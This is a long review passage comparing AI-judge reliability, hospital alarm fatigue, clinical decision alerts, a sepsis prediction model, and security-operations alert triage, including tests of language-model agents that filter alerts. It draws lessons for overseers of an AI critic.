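AI judges can score thousands of critiques, but they are least reliable when nobody knows the answer in advance. In the peer-review benchmark, the judges agreed closely on whether a review had found a planted error (their votes had correlations of about 0.9). The correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58 when they decided whether a general critique of an unaltered paper was a false alarm.

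One of the researchers checked 132 of the decisions about planted errors, all from one paper, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the AI judges had credited a critic when the researcher would not have. Nobody checked the false-alarm decisions this way, so the evidence that only 3% of general critiques are wrong comes from the AI judges alone.

Using several judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models judged 84 cases that another model had confidently judged wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121. Zubeldia and colleagues found no sign that judges favoured critics from their own company, but their test couldn't detect a mistake or preference all the judges shared.

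The choice of judge can reverse a result. *RAudit* (2026) used two judge models to assess whether critiques had improved the same set of answers. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, critiques corrected 30 more answers than they spoiled according to one judge, but spoiled 11 more than they corrected according to the stricter one. Two other models also went from a net gain to a net loss under the stricter judge.

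Human specialists could settle much of the doubt about false alarms by checking all 205 critiques that Skepthical made of the 30 unaltered papers. At half an hour each, this would take about 100 hours. It would give a much better estimate of Skepthical's precision on real papers, but it would not show how many real errors Skepthical missed, because the specialists would have to find those errors themselves.

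## What hospital alarms show about false alarms and response

Nurses have worked with unreliable alarms for decades, so hospital studies can show what people do after months or years of false alarms, when missing a real one can kill a patient. But researchers can't choose how often alarms are right on a real ward, or stop nurses from learning about their patients in other ways, so it's harder to tell why nurses respond as they do.

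### How a monitor raises an alarm

A bedside monitor reads sensors on the patient, such as electrodes that pick up the heartbeat and a clip that measures blood oxygen. The monitor raises an alarm when a measurement stays outside a set range for a few seconds, when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm, or when a sensor stops working properly.

An alarm can look convincing and still be false. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, describe a case in which the software reported ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. Six of the electrodes' seven views of the heartbeat seemed to confirm the alarm, but the seventh showed a normal rhythm, and the patient's blood pressure hadn't changed. The patient was probably doing something like brushing their teeth. The monitor usually displayed only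 two of the views, not including the one that showed a normal rhythm, so a nurse relying on those two would probably have believed the alarm.

A nurse in another room has even less information. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, studied a children's hospital where most alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone. The message gave the room number and the word "monitor", but not what was wrong, so the nurse had to stop other work and go to the room to find out.

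### Valid alarms and actionable alarms

Published figures for the share of alarms that are false or don't require action vary widely. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and 15.3% were false. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues, 2020) reports that up to 85–99% are false or clinically insignificant. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms are actionable.

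Much of the disagreement arises because the studies count different things. A valid alarm correctly reports the patient's condition, while an actionable one also calls for a response. If crying raises a child's heart rate above the limit, the alarm is valid but not actionable, which makes it the hospital equivalent of a benign trigger.

Bonafide and colleagues applied both definitions to the same alarms. In intensive care, 75.6% of alarms were valid but only 12.9% were actionable. On an ordinary ward, 38.9% were valid and 1.0% were actionable. The gap was widest for heart-rate alarms in intensive care, of which 95.4% were valid and 1.0% were actionable. Better sensors would hardly reduce those alarms, because nearly all of them were based on correct readings, so the hospital would have to change the alarm limits instead.

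Researchers also disagree about what makes an alarm actionable. Klopfenstein and colleagues labeled an alarm actionable if hospital records showed that staff changed the patient's breathing support or medication soon afterwards. Bonafide and colleagues reviewed video and also counted alarms that should have led to treatment but that staff missed or misinterpreted. If a study relies only on what staff did, it counts every alarm they wrongly ignored as non-actionable, which makes the alarms look worse than they are.

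### A month of alarms in intensive care

Drew and colleagues recorded all 2,558,760 alarms from 461 adults in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. Most were silent messages on a screen, but the 381,560 audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day. A nurse looking after two of these patients for a 12-hour shift would hear an alarm about every four minutes. If each alarm took two minutes to check, checking them all would take more than six hours of the shift.

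Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. The share that were right depended heavily on the type of alarm:

| Alarm | Number | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (uncoordinated heartbeat) | 158 | 68% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 33% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 13% |
| Pause in the heartbeat | 2,239 | 12% |
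| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 5% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (very slow heartbeat) | 1,260 | 3% |

One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in six of the seven views, produced 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would still have been false.

Many of the correct alarms didn't require treatment. Guidelines don't recommend treating an accelerated ventricular rhythm, but the hospital had set its monitors to sound an alarm for it. For ventricular tachycardia, the guidelines recommend drugs only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Only 12 of about 3,500 ventricular tachycardia alarms met that standard, leaving out the 334 correct alarms from a patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. All 12 were for life-threatening episodes, and they came from six patients, five of whom died.

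Staff could have prevented some of the other alarms by adjusting the settings. One patient had a constantly irregular heartbeat that averaged 130–135 beats a minute, just above the alarm limit of 130. The monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and replaced the alarm for the irregular rhythm with a silent message.

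### Response times after many alarms

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 40 patients and 36 nurses for 210 hours. When an alarm of a potentially critical type sounded and no clinician was in the room, they timed how long it took a nurse to enter or look in through a door or window. They then compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the two hours before the alarm.

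| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: time to answer half of alarms | Intensive care: time to answer three quarters | Ward: time to answer half of alarms | Ward: time to answer three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

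In intensive care, fast and slow responses alike took longer when there had been more non-actionable alarms. On the ward, after 80 or more non-actionable alarms, nurses still answered half the alarms about as quickly as after a few, but a quarter went unanswered for almost an hour. The ward nurses may have been choosing which alarms could wait instead of responding more slowly to all of them. But the figures for 80 or more come from only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, so a few unusual patients could explain much of the pattern.

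The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill their patients were. It also concentrated on patients with unusually many alarms. It shows that nurses responded more slowly after many non-actionable alarms, but not that those alarms caused the delay.

A larger study by the same group, published in 2017, filmed 100 patients and 38 nurses for 551 hours. Nurses took seven minutes on average to respond, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* Two specialists quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* called the response times "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital. But nurses responded to actionable alarms in under one minute on average. Bonafide concluded that the nurses were good at predicting which alarms would matter.

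The one-minute average is encouraging, but it could include some dangerously long delays. The average also comes from few cases if only about 1% of the alarms were actionable, as on the ward in the earlier study.

### How nurses decide which alarms to check

Nurses often have information about a patient that the monitor doesn't measure. In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), researchers followed nine nurses and asked about 207 of their responses to alarms. Nurses chose to ignore 67% of the alarms they heard from outside the room, without assessing the patient further. The most common reason was reassuring context, such as a medical team already being with the patient. Nurses thought treatment was necessary in only 14 of the 207 cases.

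Nurses also respond differently to different alarms. For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) filmed the rooms of ten newborn babies in a Dutch intensive care unit for about 2,400 hours. When a critical alarm sounded with no nurse in the room, a nurse arrived within 90 seconds 26% of the time. Nurses were more likely to respond to a slow heartbeat than to low oxygen, and they responded faster when a baby's condition was unstable.

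Nurses were also more likely to respond to longer alarms, with each extra 20 seconds raising the odds of a response by 15%. The median low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds, while nurses who arrived within 90 seconds took a median of 55 seconds. Many alarms would therefore have stopped before anyone could reach the room. Alarms were also brief in a Kenyan newborn unit, where 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*.

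Many harmless alarms stop by themselves, so waiting a few seconds can work as a check that takes no effort. The monitor can also delay the alarm automatically. Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, cite an estimate that delaying low-oxygen alarms by 15 seconds halves their number. But the delay has to be short, because researchers have linked periods of low oxygen longer than a minute to death and disability in very premature babies.

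### Computer alerts for doctors

Prescribing software gives doctors a different kind of alarm, such as a warning that a new drug interacts dangerously with one the patient already takes. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Doctors override most of these alerts, but that is often the right decision.

At one teaching hospital, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" drug interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. The alerts often didn't account for relevant facts about the patient, and one combination of drugs that reduce blood clotting triggered almost half of them. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only 1 alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular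 visit.

A low error rate can still mean many mistakes. If the reviewed overrides were typical, about 1,100 of the hospital's overrides (3.2%) deserved a change. Similarly, if a critic produces thousands of "very severe" critiques, an overseer who is right in 97% of its dismissals may still let many serious errors through.

#### Workload or repetition?

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for why doctors and nurse practitioners reject alerts. Clinicians might have too much information to process, or they might gradually stop responding to an alert they have seen many times. The data covered more than 1.5 million alerts to 112 clinicians in and around New York. Most were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and the rest were drug alerts.

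The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no measurable difference to how often they accepted reminders. But the acceptance rate was 30% lower for each extra reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. A reminder was a repeat if the clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time, although it should have declined if clinicians were becoming desensitised.

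These results don't rule out workload as the cause. If a doctor has time to act on only one reminder per visit, the doctor will accept a third of them when there are three and a quarter when there are four. That is a 25% drop, close to the 30% that Ancker and colleagues found. The annual number of visits doesn't measure how much a doctor has to do in each visit.

The result for repeats is also hard to interpret. A reminder may return because the doctor rejected it the first time, so low acceptance may cause repetition as well as result from it. Still, an AI critic that repeats a point the overseer has rejected adds work but no information, unless the code has changed.

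There is also some evidence that doctors respond to alerts less over time. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The doctors may have become desensitised, or they may have learned that the alerts were rarely useful.

#### Alerts graded by severity

A 2009 study by Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions. Only one hospital graded its alerts by severity. Doctors there accepted all of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other hospital, according to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*.

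The difference is large, but the two hospitals could have differed in other ways. A hospital would also get an acceptance rate of exactly 100% if its software blocked the order until the doctor changed it. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, notes that the evidence that graded alerts are feasible comes from single-site studies.

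A severity grade, unlike a likelihood alarm, doesn't show how probable a problem is. Doctors at the teaching hospital overrode most "very severe" alerts because the severe harm they warned of was unlikely for the patient being treated.

### A sepsis model with many misses and false alarms

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Hundreds of US hospitals have used a model from the software company Epic to predict it from patients' records. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that when Wong and colleagues tested the model in 2021, it caught only 33% of cases. Only 12% of its alerts were right, which means it raised about seven false alarms for each correct one.

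Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, with thresholds set so that each version caught 60% of cases and missed 40%. Among the patients the old version flagged, 7–14% developed sepsis, compared with 13–26% for the new version. This is an improvement, but at least about three quarters of the patients the new version flagged still didn't develop sepsis.

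The same model score meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 out of 100 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, even though each had adjusted the model to its own patients. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far more misses or false alarms than it expected. Overseers may likewise need to test an AI critic's confidence threshold in each setting where they use it.

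Precision also depended on what counted as a correct alert. The model updates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can exceed the threshold many times. The 13–26% precision comes from counting each hospital visit once. Only 2–4% of the individual scores above the threshold came in the four hours before sepsis began. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a period after the first.

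The model's correct predictions came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered a relevant test or treatment, depending on the health system. That could give doctors useful time, but the study measured the accuracy of the predictions, not whether the alerts saved lives.

### What happened when hospitals reduced alarms

Hospitals can remove a large share of their alarms. Pater and colleagues (2020) studied a children's hospital that cut alarm notifications from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day. Philips' *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026) reports that nurses were more satisfied and that emergency team calls and transfers to intensive care did not change. Philips sells patient monitors, so it has a commercial interest in such results.

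The lack of change is good news if the aim was to interrupt nurses less without harming patients, but it isn't evidence that patients were better off. Emergencies are also uncommon, so a small change in harm could easily go unnoticed.

In a before-and-after study by Yousefinya and colleagues, nurses in an Iranian intensive care unit attended six workshops on alarm settings, sensors and equipment. In 100 hours of observation before the workshops, there were 552 false alarms and 142 true or technical ones. In 100 hours afterwards, there were 255 false alarms and 267 true or technical ones. The share of alarms that received an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9%.

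The percentage of alarms that got an effective response rose only because there were fewer alarms, so the rise doesn't show that nurses responded better. The number of effective responses fell from 270 to 245. Nurses themselves answered nearly as many alarms before the workshops (299) as afterwards (324). True alarms almost doubled after the training, which is odd because the training was partly meant to reduce alarms. The patients may have been sicker in the second period, or the observers may have judged alarms differently. The study didn't measure whether patients did better.

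Lewandowska and colleagues describe an American hospital where new alarm policies cut alarms by 30%, but the share of staff who said that nuisance alarms were too frequent fell by only 12%. Klopfenstein and colleagues say it remains unknown whether reducing non-actionable alarms reduces alarm fatigue or improves responses. When they wrote, a standard questionnaire for measuring alarm fatigue had only recently become available, and nobody had used it to test a remedy.

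### Is it fatigue?

Nurses may respond more slowly to alarms for several reasons. They may sensibly judge that an alarm is probably unimportant, or they may be too busy. They may also have become less sensitive to alarms, so that they miss an important one or don't recognise it as important. Hospitals often call all of this alarm fatigue, but the remedies differ. Nurses who are responding sensibly need more precise alarms, and busy nurses need fewer patients or quicker checks. If nurses no longer notice alarms, the hospital may have to change how the alarms sound or have someone else watch for them.

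Surveys can't settle whether staff ignore alarms because of fatigue or for a good reason. Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, reviewed 13 studies, many of which asked nurses about their own experience. In one source they cite, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue leads to silenced or ignored alarms. But someone who ignores alarms for a good reason might also call it fatigue. By contrast, a clinician quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue from ineffective alerts, because staff didn't rely on them.

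The best evidence that nurses judge alarms sensibly is that they respond faster when an alarm is more likely to matter. In the 2017 study, they answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average and were fastest for lethal heart rhythms. In the Dutch unit, they responded more to long alarms and to alarms for unstable babies. If nurses had lost the ability to distinguish alarms, these differences should have been small.

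Workload also matters. In the 2017 study, nurses responded faster when they had only one patient. The Iranian nurses answered about 3 alarms an hour both before and after the workshops, which is consistent with a limit on how many they can answer. If they had mainly been reacting to the low share of true alarms, they should have answered many more once that share rose from a fifth to half.

Some evidence also points to lost sensitivity, but it is harder to interpret. Responses in the 2017 study became slightly slower with each hour of a shift, which could reflect tiredness or growing knowledge of the patients. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues, perhaps because they were less used to the alarms or less able to tell which ones could wait. Drew and colleagues describe the clearest evidence, a death in 2010. The patient's monitor raised several low-heart-rate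 alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. This suggests that staff didn't notice the alarms, rather than deciding to ignore them, but one death can't show how often this happens.

The 2015 study can't separate these explanations because it counted only earlier alarms from the same patient. If a child's monitor has raised 80 useless alarms in two hours, the nurse has good reason to expect the next one to be useless too. Researchers could test the explanations better by observing nurses who each have two patients. A loose sensor on one child isn't evidence about the other child's alarms, so a nurse who is judging sensibly should become slower only for the first child, while one who is overworked or desensitised should become slower for both. Researchers could then distinguish overwork from desensitisation by comparing quiet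 and busy hours after the same number of false alarms.

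## What security operations centres show about triage

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks, also receive large numbers of alarms, most of them useless. Unlike hospital patients, attackers try not to set off alarms and change their methods when a defence works. The centres keep detailed logs, so researchers can count what caused the alarms. Some researchers are also testing AI models that decide which alarms a person sees, much as an overseer might use a second AI to filter a critic's output.

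### How an alert reaches an analyst

Alerts come from detectors, many of which compare network traffic with signatures, which are patterns typical of known attacks. Central software gathers the alerts and combines related ones, and an analyst decides what to do with them. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, describe how analysts usually divide the work. Tier 1 analysts review alerts first and either close them or escalate them to tier 2. Tier 2 analysts investigate in more depth and can block the activity, deactivate an account, or pass the case further up.

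Closing an alert is like ignoring a critique, and escalating it is like putting more effort into checking the critique. Blocking the activity is like acting on the critique, and can lock out a customer or an employee if the alert is false.

Attackers make it hard to keep a detector precise. A manager interviewed by Kokulu and colleagues called foreign attackers a "moving target", because they keep buying new domain names and internet addresses. A signature that matches one address stops working when the attacker moves to another, while one loose enough to catch many variants also matches harmless activity. Another manager said he could get rid of every false positive, but only by missing some real attacks.

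### What analysts mean by a false positive

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often report security events that didn't happen, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming. The title comes from an analyst who said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them".

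The interviews suggest that most of these alarms were benign triggers. For example, one detector is right whenever it flags an outdated version of Java, which attackers can exploit, but many companies have a lot of outdated Java. Another centre spent time investigating a surge of unusual network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone.

Other alarms really were false. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data.

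A better signature could prevent that mistake, but a better detector wouldn't get rid of the Java alerts, because they are correct, like hospital alarms based on correct readings. The company has to update the software or record that it accepts the risk. Recording the risk as accepted can become dangerous, because an attacker may later exploit the weakness whose alerts the centre suppresses. An overseer of an AI critic should likewise record "correct, but we accept it" separately from "wrong", and review the accepted problems from time to time.

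From the analysts' complaints, Alahmadi and colleagues derived five properties that an alarm should have:

- **Reliable:** it depends on signs that don't change quickly, and its developers count false alarms separately from benign triggers.
- **Explainable:** it shows why it went off. One analyst had little respect for tools that give a one-sentence description and hide their logic.
- **Analytical:** it helps analysts answer the questions they would ask anyway, such as whether the activity is still going on.
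- **Contextual:** it takes account of the organisation. One centre had been caught out by a lack of traffic on a Friday, which was normal for a customer with a different working week.
- **Transferable:** it can adapt to the network of each organisation that uses it.

The study didn't test whether alarms with these properties lead to better decisions.

The interviews also revealed an incentive to escalate too much. Some centres monitor other companies' networks for a fee. Their analysts feared looking incompetent or being fined if they didn't report a real attack, so they passed many doubtful alarms on to customers, who then had to check them. In such a centre, an escalation doesn't necessarily mean that the analyst believes the alarm.

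#### A conflicting study

By contrast, 15 of the 18 people Kokulu and colleagues had interviewed for their report three years earlier said that false positives were not a major issue. Their most common complaint was that the centre didn't know which devices were on the network. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) describes a wider split among researchers, with some worrying most that detectors cover too few attacks and others that detectors aren't specific enough.

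Different definitions of a false positive may explain part of the conflict. Someone who counts a benign trigger as a correct alert will report few false positives, even if these alerts take up most of the day. Five of Kokulu's interviewees did complain of large volumes of irrelevant information about threats. The number of managers in the sample is a less likely explanation, since only one of the eight analysts who answered called false positives a problem, compared with two of the ten managers.

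Neither study can show how common the problem is. Alahmadi and colleagues found participants through professional contacts, and most of the centres were British and in the security industry. Kokulu and colleagues invited 57 people, of whom 18 agreed, and they recruited six of these through colleagues who had already taken part. Centres overwhelmed by alerts may also be less willing to spare staff for an interview. The interviews are good evidence that benign triggers exist and waste time, but counting them requires logs.

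### The Target breach

In 2013, attackers broke into the network of the American retailer Target and installed malware to steal customers' card details. Months earlier, Target had installed a $1.6 million detection system made by FireEye. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the system detected the malware and raised a high-risk alarm. Target's operations centre in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that feature off.

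People often cite the breach as an example of what too many false alarms can do. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff may have been sceptical of the alarm, but Kokulu and colleagues say the reasons for the inaction are unknown. The case shows that a correct alarm can pass one check and still be ignored, but we can't tell why this one was ignored without knowing how many similar alarms staff in Minneapolis had received and how many were false.

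Target took a normal precaution when it switched off automatic deletion. Most centres avoid automatic responses because a false alarm could disrupt the business. But without automatic deletion, an alarm would have no effect unless someone checked it. An overseer who doesn't let a critic's warnings automatically block a release should therefore decide who must look at them and how soon.

### Four years of alerts from one centre

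In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre has thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. Its network produced about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and 25,000 a day from December 2020. In the second period, a router automatically blocked the sources of 45% of the alerts.

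They sorted the 14 million or so alerts from the second period by cause:

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Benign trigger | 48.91% |
| Failed attack | 27.37% |
| Unknown | 23.72% |
| Successful attack | 0.01% |

The precision of these alerts depends on what counts as correct, as with valid and actionable alarms in hospitals. It is 0.01% if only successful attacks count, and at least 27% if failed attacks count too. An analyst deciding what to investigate mainly needs the first figure.

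About 38% of the benign triggers came from external penetration tests, in which outside specialists attack a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. These alerts would be easy to filter out if every test were on record, but the centre hadn't documented all of its benign triggers. Yang and colleagues had to do a lot of manual work to identify them, with help from two of the centre's analysts, and still couldn't explain almost a quarter of the alerts.

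Of the 11 successful attacks the centre knew of in the four years, only seven had triggered an alert, so better triage couldn't have caught the other four. With so few attacks, the detectors' true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 90%, or lower still if some attacks remain undiscovered. The useful alerts were also hard to find. When someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, only one of 24,921 alerts was related.

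Yang and colleagues suggest looking first at computers with rare combinations of alerts. All three successful attacks they checked this way stood out, but three cases are too few to show how well the method would work. An attacker who knew about it could also try to look ordinary.

### Right decisions with wrong reasons

Logs record the alarms analysts receive, but not how well analysts judge them. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 analysts at one centre in German-speaking Europe. Each had 30 minutes to judge six cases taken from the centre's own alarms, using the usual tools, and to explain each decision in writing.

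The analysts were correct in 60 of their 72 judgments, or 83%, but calling every case a false alarm would have scored 67%, because four of the six cases were false alarms. On the two real threats, the analysts were right 19 times out of 24.

Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a correct explanation. In one case, a firewall rule allowed developers to make connections that looked suspicious. Eleven analysts correctly called the alert a false alarm, but only one could say why. Several participants confirmed that they had decided because the activity felt normal, which is risky when an attacker may be trying to look normal. By contrast, when a scheduled security scan set off alarms and the company's equipment database identified the scanner, all 12 analysts recognised the false alarm and eight explained it.

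Some analysts may have understood more than they wrote, since they had only about five minutes per case and little practice at writing explanations. The researchers also had to judge which explanations were good enough. The correct verdict was unclear in at least one case, which the paper counts as a false alarm but a footnote calls a true alarm because the computer should never have produced that traffic.

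Analysts with more confidence or experience did not reliably give better explanations. Many complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the equipment database. An overseer can have the same trouble with a critique whose evidence is scattered across ten files. The critic could help by putting the relevant lines side by side.

### AI models that filter alerts

An AI model can review alerts first and decide which ones reach a person. The detector then corresponds to the critic, and its alerts to the critiques.

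*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested a language model on alert triage in a simulated company network. Detectors had raised 114 alerts, 49 of them false. The model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and closed the alert if it was at least 70% confident that the activity was harmless.

Gemini 4 closed about 90% of the false alerts, cutting them from 33 a day to about three. But it also closed 21 of the 59 scored alerts in which it could see part of an attack. A smaller Gemini model closed 31 of the 59. Some of these attacks had set off other alerts that stayed open, but of the 39 attacks the detectors had caught, 12 disappeared from the analysts' queue with Gemini 4 and 17 with the smaller model.

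Gemini 4 therefore saved analysts from about 44 false alerts and hid 12 attacks. For analysts with time to check every alert, that would have been a good trade only if a missed attack did less harm than about four wasted checks. If they could check only a few alerts a day, they would have missed some attacks anyway, but the model could then have ranked the alerts by importance instead of closing them.

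Canale also tried a stricter rule, under which the smaller model could close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and the detectors' own risk score wasn't very high. The model then closed 17 attack alerts instead of 31, and hid 11 attacks instead of 17. It had been at least 90% confident in each of those 17 closures, so its stated confidence was a weak safeguard.

As with a silent critic, random reviews would be slow to expose such mistakes when attacks are rare. If 1% of alerts showed an attack, only about 1 in 250 of the alerts Gemini 4 closed would show one.

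#### Why AI agents close real alerts

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, give some reasons for such mistakes. They replayed recorded network data and tested five common AI agent designs on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to attacks. All five used GPT-4.1 and had to search the logs for evidence themselves. The best design missed 40% of the attack alerts and the worst 70%.

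The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. One design, which chooses each search after seeing the last result, closed 99% of attack alerts when none of its searches found any records, and 30% when at least one did. But an empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing.

Asking agents to review their own decisions made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The agents also made about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating it, although people may never look at a closed alert again.

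Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which has a higher standard of evidence for closing an alert:

1. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict. It must treat an empty search as a gap in the evidence.
2. A second agent, which can't see the first one's reasoning, challenges the verdict.
3. A third agent decides, or asks for more evidence. It can close the alert only if there is positive evidence of harmless activity or the search has been thorough enough.

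AIDA missed 3% of the attack alerts, sent 18% of all alerts to analysts, and cost about 11 cents per alert. The challenge and the final decision seem to have helped mainly by removing false alarms. In a test on 300 alerts, the first agent alone caught 93% of the attack alerts, the same as the full system, but it raised five false alarms while the full system raised one.

The result may depend heavily on the data. Two kinds of website scanning produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and AIDA missed four of the other five. In a second recorded scenario with more varied attacks, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

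#### Comparing the systems

Two other tests reported few missed attacks. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) used 794 cases to evaluate an agent built at Amazon Web Services. The cases replayed the patterns of real incidents in test environments. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models on alerts from two public datasets, and the table shows Claude 4.5 Sonnet's result on the larger one.

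| System | Alerts | Share that were attacks | Attack alerts wrongly closed | False alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 (Canale) | 114 | 57% | 36% | 90% |
| Best of five designs (Tsegai and colleagues) | 1,247 | 18% | 40% | over 99% |
| AIDA (Tsegai and colleagues) | 1,247 | 18% | 3% | 99% |
| Amazon's agent (Begimher and colleagues) | 794 | 60% | 3% | 73% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (*Before You Hand Over the Wheel*) | 100 | 50% | 0% | 92% |

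Only the second and third rows come from the same alerts, so the table can't show which system is best. The systems in those two rows used the same model, so the difference in their results suggests that the rules for gathering evidence and closing alerts can matter a great deal. Attacks were far more common in all the tests than in the Illinois logs. If only 1% of alerts were attacks, about 4% of the alerts that Amazon's agent escalated would be real attacks.

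Begimher and colleagues write that experienced analysts typically catch 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms, but cite no study for these figures. They also measured whether the agent did more than "alert parroting", their term for repeating information already in the alert. On real attacks, the agent found 42% of the additional facts that security engineers expected a good investigation to uncover. Like the analysts in Moosmann's study, it was much better at reaching the right verdict than at giving the full reasons for it.

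Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) report in *CORTEX* that a team of agents lowered the false-positive rate from 25% to 14%, but took about two and a half minutes per alert instead of 45 seconds. Their main results don't give the share of real threats the system caught. They also say they calculated the false-positive rate from alerts wrongly judged "non-actionable", which would normally count as misses, so it is unclear what improved.

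### Tying displayed confidence to the cost of errors

A detector could also show analysts how confident it is and recommend what to do at that level. Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated this idea in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (January 2026). They assumed that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Under the formula for an overseer who can't check, an analyst should then escalate any alert whose chance of being real is above 1/11, or about 0.09.

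The simulation compared three displays on a public set of network data, using two detectors. No analysts took part. A fixed rule stood in for what people would do with each display:

| Detector | Display | Assumed rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Verdict only | Escalate from 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| | Raw confidence | Escalate from 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
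| | Calibrated confidence with recommendation | Escalate from 0.09 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Verdict only | Escalate from 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| | Raw confidence | Escalate from 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| | Calibrated confidence with recommendation | Escalate from 0.09 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The recommended threshold greatly reduced the total cost with both detectors, which illustrates how poorly a threshold of 0.5 can perform when misses are much worse than false alarms. The simulation doesn't test whether the display would change anyone's behaviour, because it assumes that everyone who sees the recommendation follows it. Real analysts might stop trusting a system that recommends escalating alerts it rates as 90% likely to be harmless.

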